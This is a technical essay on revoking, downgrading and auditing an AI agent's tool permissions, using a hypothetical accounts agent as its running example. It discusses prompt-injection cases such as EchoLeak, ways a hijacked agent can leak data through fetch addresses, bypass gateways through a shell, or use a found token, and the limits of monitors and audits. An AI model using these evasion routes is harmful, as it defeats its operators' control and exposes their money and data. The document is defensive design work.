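Unnecessary refusals may be a bigger problem. Suppose the manager approves two corrections to the same supplier record, both based on version 7. The first correction creates version 8, so the service refuses the second, even if the corrections affect different fields. In one of the LangChain experiments, all five models sent two such writes together and had the second refused. The company can reduce these refusals by attaching approvals to individual fields, as long as each approval covers every field that matters to the decision.

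Santos-Grueiro proved the main safety properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The properties hold only if every protected write goes through the checking service, the policy lists every relevant fact, and the services that supply evidence are honest. Under those conditions, the protection doesn't depend on the model. This matters because in a separate study, all five models usually completed their tasks without authority when nothing alerted them to a change.

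### Copies held by sub-agents

Suppose the accounts agent divides a month's invoices among ten sub-agents and gives each a copy of its ledger token. If the harness then takes the token away from the main agent, the sub-agents can still use their copies. If each sub-agent writes to the ledger every ten seconds and the revocation depends on a 60-minute token expiring, they would make an average of 1,800 more writes before it expires.

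*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) found that three common agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not limit delegated permissions or pass on revocations by default. Developers have to add both features themselves.

Their solution is a broker that issues a new token whenever one agent delegates work to another. The new token can cover less than the original but never more, it expires quickly, and it works only for the sub-agent that receives it. The broker checks every call and records which token came from which. Cancelling the main agent's token therefore cancels the tokens of its sub-agents, and of any further agents they have started:

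```
main agent: read and change all supplier records      revoked
├── sub-agent A: change the printing firm's record    stops working
│   └── sub-agent C: read the printing firm's record  stops working
└── sub-agent B: read the courier's record            stops working
```

The company can also revoke only sub-agent A's token, which stops A and C and leaves B working.

In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent with a copied token could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5, exactly the work it had been given. This gap depends on how small the delegated tasks are, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. The more general result is that the broker's limit doesn't grow when the company adds more tools or records. The tests used scripted behaviour without a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related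 product.

The broker also rejected a token derived from a revoked one. It could not stop an attacker who had both a stolen token and the means to impersonate the agent it belonged to, so the company has to protect agent identities separately.

MI9, described by Wang and colleagues, similarly tracks permissions with a delegation graph that records what each sub-agent inherits, with rules on who may delegate permissions and when they expire. Neither design covers an agent with independent authority. If the accounts agent sends payment requests to a finance agent that has its own bank credential, revoking the accounts agent's permissions leaves that credential working. The finance agent would have to check, for each request, whether the sender is still allowed to ask for a payment.

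### Open connections and stored credentials

Some services check a credential only when a connection opens. A harness that keeps a database connection open may go on writing after an administrator has changed the password, because nothing makes it log in again. Whoever revokes access then has to close existing connections or make the database check permissions on every operation. They also have to stop programs the agent has already started. If the agent used `run_shell` to start a script that edits records in the background, blocking further calls to `run_shell` doesn't stop the script.

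Cutting off an operation can leave its work unfinished. SailPoint, which makes software for managing employees' access to company systems, has a connector to Microsoft's identity service that can respond to continuous access evaluation. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns that if an administrator disables the connector's own account during a long operation, such as collecting account records, the operation fails. Collecting the records again may be only a nuisance, but for the ledger, the company should group related changes in a transaction, so that closing the connection undoes them all instead of leaving some in place.

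A revocation also has to reach stored copies of credentials. The gateway may keep a token in memory to avoid fetching it for every call, and the agent may have saved another copy in a file. Deleting the gateway's copy is quick but doesn't affect the file. Cancelling the token at the policy service invalidates both copies, provided the ledger service looks tokens up or receives pushed events. Binding the token to the gateway's identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does for sub-agents, makes the copy in the file useless from the start.

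### When the policy service is down

Suppose the policy service fails at 15:00, while the agent is halfway through a batch of invoices. The gateway still has a copy of the agent's permissions from 14:59, but it can't check whether anyone has changed them since. It has to either refuse the agent's calls or allow them based on the 14:59 copy.

Shajari lets a gateway use a stored copy until it reaches a set age. After that, the gateway must refuse any action with serious consequences unless it can obtain a new decision. CommitGate also refuses a write when required evidence is unavailable, although Santos-Grueiro did not test how it behaves during an outage.

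Refusing calls during a policy service outage is safer because a manager may be trying to revoke a permission at that moment. It also prevents someone who has hijacked the agent from keeping its permissions by overloading the service or blocking its messages.

The argument for allowing calls is that most outages have nothing to do with an attack. On the earlier figures, letting a session continue would cost about £2 on average, even if every harmful session succeeded. Late payments and an idle accounts team could easily cost more. Refusing calls can also leave the books wrong, for instance if the agent has paid a bill but then can't record the payment. It would also let an attacker who only wants to cause disruption stop every agent in the company by bringing down one service.

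Longer-lasting permissions mean that fewer calls require this choice. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for Power Platform, its set of tools for building business applications, lists resilience among the benefits of long-lived tokens, because software renews them less often. The drawback is that a pushed revocation must get through even while part of the system is failing.

The £2 estimate assumes that outages and attacks happen independently, which is reasonable for a power cut but not if an attacker can cause the outage. The gateway should therefore refuse `pay_bill` calls once its copy is more than a few seconds old, because one call can cause the whole loss. It should also refuse `fetch_web` calls at that point, since they can carry data out. It can allow `query_ledger` calls for longer, because looking up the company's own records changes nothing and helps staff see which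 bills the agent has paid.

The unrecorded payment needs a narrow exception. Before the agent pays a bill, the policy service could issue a single-use permit for the matching ledger entry, valid for perhaps an hour and limited to that invoice and amount. The agent could then record the payment during an outage without general write access. The permit would also remain valid after a revocation, but it could only be used to add one correct entry to the books.

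## What makes a tool read-only

The gateway can keep allowing `query_ledger` during an outage, or after a downgrade, only if the tool cannot change the ledger. The tool's name doesn't guarantee this, because if it passes whatever text it receives to the database, a hijacked agent can use it to send a `DELETE` command. Even a tool limited to lookups can still cause changes, since the database may log the query and keep a copy of the result in memory. A useful definition of "read-only" therefore has to allow side effects such as log entries but exclude tools that can delete ledger records.

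### Protected state

The company first has to list its protected state, meaning the data and settings the agent must not change. For the accounts agent after a downgrade, this might include the ledger, the supplier records, the bank balance and the agent's own permissions, but not the database's temporary copies. A tool is read-only if no input to it can change the protected state:

```
protected(s) = the part of state s that must not change
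t(x, s)      = the state after tool t runs with input x in state s

t is read-only if, for every input x and every state s,
    protected(t(x, s)) = protected(s)
```

The definition covers every input because an injection can make the agent use unusual ones. Suppose a reporting tool returns a supplier's payment history and has an optional argument that saves the report over an existing file. The agent may never have used that argument, but if the company's files are protected, the tool isn't read-only.

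If all the agent's tools are read-only for the same protected state, no sequence of calls to them can change that state. The company can therefore check its tools one at a time. A single tool that can change the state, such as `run_shell`, removes the guarantee for the whole set.

Anything missing from the list has no protection. In the attack on GitHub's Copilot described earlier, the important change was to the agent's settings file. A company that had listed only its source code could have classed a tool that could edit that file as read-only.

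### Sending data out

A tool can be read-only and still leak. To retrieve a page, `fetch_web` sends its address to an outside server, and a hijacked agent can write a supplier's account number into the address. The company's records stay the same, but the attacker now has the number. The company therefore needs to check a second property, that no input makes the tool send data outside. The accounts agent's tools show that neither property implies the other, assuming that `query_ledger` accepts only lookups and that the ledger doesn't notify suppliers of changes:

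| Tool | Can change the company's records or money | Can send data outside |
|---|---|---|
| `query_ledger` | No | No |
| `fetch_web` | No | Yes, in the address |
| `update_ledger` | Yes | No |
| `pay_bill` | Yes | Yes, in the payment reference |

A local read, such as `query_ledger`, fetches the user's own data and has no outward effect. An external read, such as `fetch_web`, sends a request outside the user's system.

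EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, disclosed data through an ordinary image fetch. Dongol notes that the request went to a permitted Microsoft Teams address, which forwarded it to the attacker, so restricting fetches to approved domains didn't prevent the leak. Microsoft's patch reportedly strips embedded images and some links from incoming outside content. A fence that revoked image fetching would also stop the leak, but the user would lose the images in legitimate emails. By contrast, the published version of the attack on GitHub's Copilot disclosed no data, but it started a calculator by running a command that the user hadn't approved.

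Allowing only complete, fixed addresses is stricter than approving domains. One of Dongol's model agents can fetch only a single address, with no data attached. An injection can still trigger an unwanted fetch, but it can't use the address to leak data. With a longer list, the choice of address can carry information. If the list has 1,024 pages, each fetch can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. An eight-digit account number takes about 27 bits, so three fetches can send one if the attacker can see which pages the agent requests.

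### Queries and commands

Programmers have separated reads from writes for decades. Bertrand Meyer introduced command-query separation in his book *Object Oriented Software Construction*. In Fowler's summary, *Command Query Separation* (2005), a query returns a result without changing the system's observable state, while a command changes the state and returns no value.

Because the rule forbids only observable changes, a query may save its result to answer the same question faster next time, as long as later answers stay the same. The rule is a design guideline for programmers, so a function labelled as a query may still break it. The rule also doesn't restrict what a query may send to another company's server.

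Audit logs often make it hard to classify a tool as read-only. According to ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015), the law in some fields requires a record of every query, so even a tool that only looks up data must write to a log. A company can still treat such a tool as read-only if it can add log entries but not change existing ones. The company should still be careful about logging the agent's search text, because a hijacked agent can put instructions in it, and another agent that later reads the log may obey them.

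### Safe web requests

RFC 9110, the standard for HTTP requests between browsers and web servers, defines a method as safe if the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET, which retrieves a page, is safe, while DELETE is not. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that the server may still log a safe request or keep statistics. A safe request can even cost somebody money, such as when an advertiser pays for a click on an advertisement.

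This definition covers what the client asked for, not everything that happens as a result. According to an early version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, nobody can guarantee that a GET request will have no side effects, and some websites rely on those side effects. The definition is reasonable for browsers, which can load pages in advance on the assumption that doing so is harmless, but it is a weak guarantee for an agent that an attacker may control.

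Suppose a supplier portal emails a link that confirms new bank details as soon as someone opens it. The accounts agent opens the link with `fetch_web`, which sends a GET request, and the details change. HTTP defines GET as a safe method, but `fetch_web` is not read-only if the portal's records are part of the protected state.

Safe methods can also send data outside the company. A GET request can carry data in its address, and a newer safe method, QUERY, can carry much more. The IETF, which develops internet standards, defined QUERY in a document that http.dev's *HTTP Methods* lists as RFC 10008. A QUERY request is expected to have a body, the part of a request that can hold a long search or a whole document. A filter that allowed every safe method would therefore let a hijacked agent send out entire files.

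### Read-only database transactions

In the PostgreSQL database, a program can declare a transaction read-only. According to the *SET TRANSACTION* documentation, PostgreSQL then refuses commands that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, as well as commands that create or remove tables or change permissions, but this "does not prevent all writes to disk".

Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, explained in a mailing-list post on temporary tables that a read-only transaction is meant to prevent changes visible to other transactions. This defines read-only relative to a protected state, which here is whatever other users of the database can see. He thought that even creating a temporary table would break the rule, because it adds an entry to a catalogue that other transactions can read. PostgreSQL does not allow creating a temporary table in a read-only transaction, but it does allow writes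 to an existing one.

A read-only transaction can still lock a table and make the accounts team wait to update it. It can also call a function that emails someone or contacts another server. If the function opens a second connection to the same database, it may even change the ledger, because the read-only restriction covers only the original transaction.

A database session can make its transactions read-only by default, but an agent that writes its own database commands may be able to override that default with a later command. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter setting that can last for the whole session. It stops the database from issuing the transaction numbers needed for writing. Google suggests it for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, among other uses.

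| Definition | What a read must leave unchanged | What it still permits | Prevents data from leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-query separation | The observable state of the system | Saved results and other hidden bookkeeping | No |
| Safe HTTP methods | Anything the client would be asking to change | Logs, charges and other effects the server adds | No |
| PostgreSQL read-only transactions | Database content that other transactions can see | Temporary data, locks and functions with outside effects | No |

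PostgreSQL's definition is closest to what the accounts agent needs, because the database rejects forbidden commands whatever the agent intended. But the company still has to consider effects outside the database and check separately whether data can leave.

### Reads that change something

Whether `read_mail` is read-only can depend on how the accounts team uses the inbox, because opening a message usually marks it as read. If staff work through the unread messages each morning, a hijacked agent could open a fraud warning from the bank and make them less likely to notice it. In that case, the unread markers should be part of the protected state, and a tool that changes them isn't read-only. If nobody uses the markers, the company can leave them out of the protected state.

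Opening a message can also send data outside. A mail tool may return a read receipt or load an image from the sender's server, so the sender learns that someone opened the message. Such a tool performs an external read, even though it appears to read only the user's own mail.

A tool that takes the next invoice from a queue isn't read-only, because it removes the invoice as well as returning it. If another program was due to process that invoice, that program will never receive it, and the bill may go unpaid. Fowler accepts a similar operation, removing the top item from a stack, as a convenient exception to command-query separation. A read-only version of the queue tool would show the next invoice without removing it.

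Queries can also cost money, which is easy to overlook. If a cloud database charges £10 for a large query and a hijacked agent runs it 500 times, the company owes £5,000 even though the ledger hasn't changed. That's as much as the agent could have paid out in one bill without approval. The company can include its database budget in the protected state, so that an unlimited query tool no longer counts as read-only, or it can limit spending separately. Either way, it needs to cap how much the agent can run.

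Finally, a tool can satisfy both properties and still expose a secret. If `query_ledger` returns a supplier's bank details, the call changes nothing and sends nothing outside the company, but it puts the details in the model's input. The agent could then send them out with another tool or include them in a reply. If the secret is a password, the agent might also use it to gain write access elsewhere, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found.

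Read-only tools therefore need limits on what they return, particularly when a downgrade replaces `pay_bill` with a lookup of past payments. The agent can no longer send money, but it may gain access to the payment history.

### Exempting local reads from checks

Sorting tools into local reads, external reads and writes can make a defence less disruptive. Shavit (2026), of the security company Silverfort, tests this on the AgentDojo benchmark in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*.

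Before the agent reads any tool output, a language model turns the user's request into a plan called an intent graph. The plan lists the tools the task needs, limits on their arguments where the request determines them, and any necessary order of steps. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan, typically in 5.7 microseconds. In one example, a user asks who is invited to an event, and the event's description contains an injected instruction to send an email. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email.

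Plans often leave out lookups that a harmless task needs. With every check enabled, the audit flagged at least one call in 40 per cent of harmless tasks. In one set of plans, 32 of the 73 harmless calls it flagged were local reads, such as listing the channels in a messaging service.

Shavit read the descriptions of AgentDojo's 69 tools and sorted them by hand into 44 local reads, one external read and 24 tools that write or act outwardly. The external read is `get_webpage`, which works like the accounts agent's `fetch_web`. Local reads are exempt on the reasoning that an injected lookup does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and the audit still checks those later calls.

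| Checks | Attack success at the harmful step | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% |
| Full audit, including the order of steps | 2.0% | 31.1% |
| Full audit, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| Full audit, local reads and `get_webpage` exempt | 5.8% | 17.5% |

Exempting local reads nearly halved the share of harmless tasks blocked by the tool and argument checks, without increasing the number of attacks that succeeded at the harmful step. Also exempting `get_webpage` reduced blocking under the full audit but nearly tripled attack success.

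The unchanged attack figures are less impressive than they look because Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that isn't a local read, so exempting local reads was unlikely to affect whether the audit caught it. When Shavit instead counted from the first malicious call of any kind, the exemption raised attack success under the full audit from 3.3 to 11.4 per cent. Many of those first calls were lookups, such as email searches, that came before the damage. Nearly every successful attack in the benchmark included a write or an external call, which is a more informative result. In the test set, only two successful attacks had no such call among the ones Shavit labelled malicious.

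The 8.8 per cent figure also leaves out interruptions from calls that the audit flags for review instead of blocking. It flags a call when a permitted tool is used with unexpected arguments. The 4.3 per cent figure includes flagged attacks as stopped, so the company would have to hold flagged calls to get that protection. Flags and blocks together would interrupt 25.4 per cent of harmless tasks. A second language model, acting as reviewer, cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls that were still flagged and none of 226 malicious ones, which helps but leaves most of the interruptions in place.

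A simpler defence performed nearly as well, and Shavit doesn't claim to have outperformed it. AgentDojo's own filter, which, like ToolFilter, picks the tools at the start, reduced attack success to 6.5 per cent in recorded runs without lowering the share of harmless tasks completed. ToolFilter did lower that share, so such filters seem to vary in how they affect ordinary work.

All of the audit's security figures come from replaying old records of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, without running the agent again. A replay cannot show whether an agent would find another route after a refusal, so the figures may overstate security. The replay also counts a blocked task as a failure, although a live agent might have found a legitimate way to finish.

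Shavit tried to check this with a live pilot using GPT-5.2. In 20 test runs without a defence, the agent read the injected text every time but never obeyed it. This left no successful attacks for the audit to prevent, and Shavit did not test the defended versions. Twenty runs are too few to show that the newer model is immune. Even if attacks succeeded 5 per cent of the time, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes in 20 runs. The attacks also came from a standard template and were not adapted to the audit.

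The exemption depends on classifying the tools correctly. Shavit acknowledges that an attack could evade the audit by leaking data through reads alone or through a tool wrongly classed as a local read. A company using the method would have to classify its own tools and test what they do, because a tool may mark messages as seen or load images from a stranger's server even if its description omits this.

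## Building read-only variants and switching to them

A company that withdraws `update_ledger` may need to build a read-only replacement. Suppose that before saving a change, `update_ledger` shows the agent a supplier's full record, including corrections waiting for approval, while `query_ledger` returns only a summary. An agent that lost `update_ledger` would no longer see those corrections. The company could build a variant, `view_record`, that returns the full record and saves nothing. It would then have to choose which component refuses writes, and move the agent to the new tool without leaving a record half changed.

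### Where to block the write

The company can enforce the variant in five places. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest, assuming the agent still has `run_shell` and can use it to contact the ledger service with any credential it finds.

| Where the company enforces the variant | What refuses a write | Does it stop a write through `run_shell`? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate credential without write rights | The ledger service | Yes, if the agent can't find a stronger credential |
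| A replica or snapshot | The copy, which can't change the original | Yes, on the same condition |
| A read-only mode in the tool's own server | The tool server | No, if its credential can still write |
| A gateway that filters calls | The gateway | Only if the ledger service accepts no other calls |
| A label on the tool | Nothing | No |

With a separate credential, the ledger service refuses every write, whether the request comes from `view_record`, a faulty gateway or a shell command. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* gives an example in which looking up a user requires the scope `user:read`, while deleting one requires `user:write` and `admin`. If a client's token lacks the scopes for a sensitive operation, the server prompts the client to authorise again with broader ones. After a downgrade, the harness must not answer such a prompt automatically, because that would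 restore the withdrawn access.

A credential that looks read-only may have hidden write access. In PostgreSQL, a function can run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's, so an account that can only read tables may still change them by calling such a function. The company has to check which functions the account can call as well as which tables it can read.

A replica, like the one Replit gives its agent, keeps the agent away from the original data, but the replica may be out of date. If the accounts agent pays a bill and the replica is 30 seconds behind, a lookup ten seconds later shows the bill as unpaid. The downgraded agent can't pay it again, but it might tell a manager to. `view_record` should therefore return the time of the copy along with each record. A nightly snapshot is good enough for questions about last year's spending, but it won't show which bills the agent paid this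 morning.

Some tool servers have a built-in read-only mode. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server has one, which GitHub recommends for sensitive environments, tests in production and demonstrations. In this mode, an agent can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, users of the remote server turn the mode on with a request header or a special address, while users of a local server set a flag or an environment variable. A company that moves between the two should check that the mode still works.

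This mode restricts the tools but not the access token behind them, so an agent that can obtain the token through a shell can still push changes. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that, for its own automated workflows, GitHub runs the server in read-only mode, sends writes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a gateway to decide which tools an agent can see. Google Cloud's read-only session for PostgreSQL is similar to GitHub's mode, except that the database itself refuses the write.

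A gateway can filter calls before they reach the tool server. The latest version of the Model Context Protocol, released on 28 July 2026, makes this easier. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each HTTP request now has the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise the call without reading the rest of the request. The name is enough to distinguish `view_record` from `update_ledger`.

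Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `execute_sql`, a tool that accepts any database command as text, so its name doesn't show whether a call reads or writes. The server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers, but the argument copied in the example is the region where the command runs, which doesn't show this either. The gateway would have to analyse the command and know what every function in it does. A safer design offers a few fixed queries and lets the agent fill in only the supplier and the dates.

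A request's header can also differ from its body. A script that the agent starts through `run_shell` might put `view_record` in the header and `update_ledger` in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes an error code for mismatched headers, but a gateway that reads only headers is safe only if the server behind it checks them against the body.

A gateway works faster because it can refuse the next call, whereas a change of credential may take time to reach the ledger service. The company should use both, so that the gateway stops ordinary calls at once and the ledger service refuses any that bypass the gateway.

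### What the protocol's labels mean

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. A post on annotations from the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that concern a tool's behaviour:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can they be destructive and not just additive? | Yes |
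| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool interact with outside entities? | Yes |

The defaults are worst-case, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as destructive. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

An accurate label can still be misleading. A developer could truthfully label `fetch_web` read-only, and only `openWorldHint` would show that it contacts outside servers. These labels fit `pay_bill` even less well. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, a tool with `destructiveHint` set to false makes only additive updates. A payment adds a line to the bank statement and deletes nothing, so an honest developer might label `pay_bill` non-destructive. A client that relied on this label could warn the user before removing a duplicate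 supplier entry but not before sending £4,200 to a fraudster.

A dishonest server can label a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When developers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

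An annotation is only a value in the tool's description, so even a truthful one from a trusted server doesn't prevent a write unless another component refuses it. The Model Context Protocol's post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which software enforces. It recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

GitHub's read-only mode uses tool labels as part of enforcement. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reproduces the source code, in which the server leaves out every tool that doesn't have `readOnlyHint` set to true. This is reasonable because GitHub writes both the labels and the server that acts on them. Forgetting a label is only a nuisance, since it removes a harmless tool, but a writing tool wrongly labelled as read-only stays available. A company that copies this design should therefore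 concentrate its tests on the tools labelled read-only. Only about 17 per cent of users enable the mode, according to the protocol's post.

### When a server's tool list changes

A client, which for the accounts agent is the harness, requests the list of tools from a Model Context Protocol server and passes it to the model. If the list changes later, the server should notify any client subscribed to such changes. The notice doesn't contain the new list, so the client has to request it.

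Until the July version, a server could also change the list in response to what the agent did. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server that reveals its query tools only after the agent calls a connection tool. The current specification forbids this. If one server provided all the accounts agent's tools, it could no longer respond to a `read_mail` call by dropping `update_ledger` from the list.

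The list may still depend on the credential sent with the request. The harness can therefore switch to a credential without write rights and request the list again, and the server can leave out `update_ledger`. This suits a downgrade well because the visible tools follow from the agent's actual rights, so the company has one thing to change instead of two that might be inconsistent.

Alexander proposed the rule mainly so that clients could store and reuse tool lists. Under the new rules, a program that starts many sub-agents can fetch each server's list once and pass it on, whereas it previously had to fetch every list again for each sub-agent.

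Stored lists can delay a downgrade, though. A client may keep each list for a set time, five minutes in the specification's example, so a sub-agent that inherits an old list may still see `update_ledger` after the main agent has lost that tool. Each list also has a scope that determines whether shared intermediaries may store it. If the list depends on the credential, the server should mark it private; otherwise, an intermediary could give the downgraded agent the longer list.

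Clients may also ignore the notice. *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, reports that the notice had no effect during a session, so users would have to restart before new tools appeared. When the harness itself triggers the downgrade, it can edit the tool list it shows the model without waiting for a notice. A stale list shouldn't make the ledger less safe if the ledger service refuses the write, but it will cause failed calls.

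### Removing, replacing or refusing a tool

The harness can remove `update_ledger` from the model's tool list, keep the name but change what the tool does, or leave the list unchanged and refuse calls to the tool. The choice depends partly on cost.

Model providers commonly use prompt caching, which means they store their computations on the beginning of an input and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Tool descriptions usually come before the conversation, so removing one forces the provider to process everything after it again. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order because reordering an unchanged list would also lose the stored work.

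Suppose the accounts agent's input has reached 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. If the provider charges £2 per million new tokens and £0.20 per million stored ones, the cost of reading the input for the next call is:

```
list unchanged:   60,000 × £0.20 / 1,000,000 = £0.012
list changed:     60,000 × £2.00 / 1,000,000 = £0.120
```

The change costs about 11p once, because the provider can then store the new version. This is small, since on the earlier figures withdrawing the tools would be worthwhile even if it cost £2 per session. The cost would matter more for a coding agent that has a very long input and permissions that change every few minutes.

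Some systems avoid the cost by restricting the tools without changing the list. With OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, a developer sends the full list every time but names the subset that the model may currently call. Manus, a general-purpose agent launched in 2025, used a lower-level method called masking, which rules out some of the tokens a language model could choose next. If the harness rules out the tokens that would complete the name `update_ledger`, the model can't produce a call to that tool. Both methods reduce wasted calls, but neither is an enforcement point for the ledger.

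Removing a tool also creates a mismatch in the model's input, because the tool list no longer includes `update_ledger` but the conversation still contains the agent's earlier calls to it and their successful results. The model may copy those calls and request the tool again. Under the Model Context Protocol, a request for an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the client may leave out of the model's input. However, the client should pass on errors from within a tool so the model can adjust. The harness should therefore catch calls to a withdrawn tool and return an explanation as a tool error, not a protocol error. The company should also check that its model provider accepts conversations containing calls to tools that are no longer listed.

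| Method | Prompt cache | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove `update_ledger` from the list | Lost once | The conversation still contains calls to it |
| Keep the name but make it read-only | Kept only if the description stays the same | An unchanged description would be false |
| Keep the list and refuse calls | Kept | The agent may waste calls on a tool it can't use |

Keeping a tool's name while making it read-only seems the worst choice. If the harness updates the description, it loses the cache, just as it would by removing the tool. If it doesn't, the model still has the description of a tool that edits records, and may take any ordinary reply as a sign that the edit worked. Staff reading the log could make the same mistake.

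The harness can list `view_record` next to `update_ledger` from the start, since offering it early does no harm. To downgrade the agent mid-session, the harness then only has to refuse `update_ledger`, and the list stays the same. It can leave `update_ledger` out of the list when it starts a new session, because there is no cached conversation to lose.

### Never report a write that didn't happen

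Whatever method the company chooses, a read-only variant must never report that it has saved something. Suppose the accounts agent pays the printing firm £4,200, loses write access, and then calls `update_ledger` to record the payment. If the substitute replies "saved", the agent will probably move on to the next invoice and tell the manager that the books are complete. The ledger still shows the bill as unpaid, so someone may pay it again. If the substitute refuses the call instead, the payment still goes unrecorded, but the agent can tell the manager that it is missing.

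The requirement is stricter than not lying outright. An empty reply, or the supplier's record without any comment, could also look like success to a model that asked for a change. The reply should state the outcome explicitly:

```
tool:        update_ledger
saved:       no
reason:      write access withdrawn at 14:00
still works: view_record, query_ledger
```

A read-only variant can still show what a change would do. If the agent proposes new bank details, the tool could return the old and new account numbers, mark the change as a preview, and let the agent pass the preview to a manager. As with the fence, the harness should keep refusals out of the agent's replies to suppliers.

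MI9's execution isolation does the opposite. Its simulated tools return what Wang and colleagues call "realistic but inert responses". A hijacked agent deceived by a convincing confirmation may reveal the rest of the attack, whereas a refusal might lead it to stop or try another route.

But if the company isolated the agent after every alarm from the detector described earlier, about 100 of every 109 isolated sessions would be honest, and the payments the agent attempted after isolation would never go through. The simulation would also have to be consistent. If `pay_bill` returned a false confirmation while `query_ledger` read the real books, the payment would be missing from the ledger, and the agent might try to make it again.

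The company can therefore use simulated results for investigation, but not to continue its own work. Before isolating the agent, the company should stop the agent's reports and messages from reaching anyone who might act on them. Afterwards, it should discard everything the agent produced in isolation and redo the work from the last real result. At the milder level of tool restriction, Wang and colleagues want the agent to receive feedback it can interpret, to prevent what they call confusion loops. That feedback can be a clear refusal but not a false confirmation.

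### Switching `update_ledger` to `view_record`

The company can carry out the downgrade in seven steps:

```
1. Stop      Refuse new update_ledger calls at every enforcement point.
2. Settle    Find out what happened to each call already in progress.
3. Re-key    Cancel the write credential and supply a read-only one.
4. Relist    Update the tool list, or keep it and refuse calls.
5. Tell      Give the model the new permissions and the settled results.
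6. Log       Record the reason, the time, and the old and new permissions.
7. Test      Try a write that must fail and a read that must succeed.
```

If the trigger is an untrusted invoice, the harness has to complete all seven steps before it shows the text to the model.

The order of the early steps matters. If the harness tried to settle existing calls before refusing new ones, the agent could keep adding to them. If it cancelled the credential before settling them, it might cut off a change that takes several writes and leave the record half edited. For example, the agent might have three corrections under way when the downgrade starts at 14:00:

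| Correction | State at 14:00 | What the harness does | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's address | Saved at 13:59 | Nothing | Saved |
| Printing firm's tax number | The ledger service has begun the write | Waits for the result | Saved, not saved or unknown |
| Caterer's phone number | Waiting in a queue | Cancels it | Not saved |

The printing firm's correction is the difficult case because the ledger service might already have saved the change when the connection breaks. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol, if this happens before the reply arrives, the client loses the request and has to send it again as a new one. Repeating a correction to a tax number is probably harmless, but repeating an entry for a £4,200 payment could record it twice. Instead of resending the request, the harness should look up the record through `view_record`, using the live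 ledger because a replica may lag behind. If it still can't establish the result after, say, ten seconds, it should report the result as unknown and ask the accounts team to check. If it guessed that the change was "not saved", the agent or a colleague might enter it again.

Waiting for a write to finish is reasonable when the agent made the request before it read anything hostile. It's riskier when the downgrade follows an alarm, because the write may be part of the attack. In that case the harness should cancel any write the ledger service hasn't saved, even if that means undoing a partly completed change, and list recent saved changes for a person to review.

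Changing the credential includes closing connections opened with the old one and cancelling copies that sub-agents hold. The harness should also replace any stored tool lists that sub-agents would inherit. The message to the model should state what the agent has lost, what it can still use and which corrections the ledger service saved. The log should record the same information, the trigger and an identifier for each credential, but never the credentials themselves.

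The final test should use a supplier record that the company keeps only for testing, so that no damage is done if the change unexpectedly succeeds. Before the downgrade, an agent with write access should be able to change the record. Afterwards, the same change should fail because the agent lacks permission. It could also fail because the request contains an error or the ledger service is down. The earlier successful change shows that the request was valid, and still being able to read the record rules out an outage.

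The test should use the agent's own credentials to attempt a write through each known route to the ledger, including a direct request from `run_shell`. If any write succeeds, the downgrade has failed and the harness should stop the agent. If every write fails, the agent may still be able to write through a route the company has overlooked.

### Withdrawing tools by risk tier

Writing a read-only variant and a switching procedure for every tool takes work. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coarser method that disables whole categories of tools. The system puts each tool in one of five risk tiers and lowers the highest permitted tier, one level at a time, as it detects attacks or unsafe calls. The table shows how this would affect the accounts agent if the company classed `pay_bill` as destructive.

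| Level | What SafeHarness disables | What the accounts agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Destructive tools | `pay_bill` |
| 2 | Network tools as well | `fetch_web` |
| 3 | Tools that execute commands as well | `run_shell` |
| 4 | Everything except read-only tools | `update_ledger` |

This is easy to apply to a large set of tools, because an engineer only has to choose a tier for each one. It also separates network access from read-only access, so being read-only isn't enough to keep `fetch_web` available at level 4.

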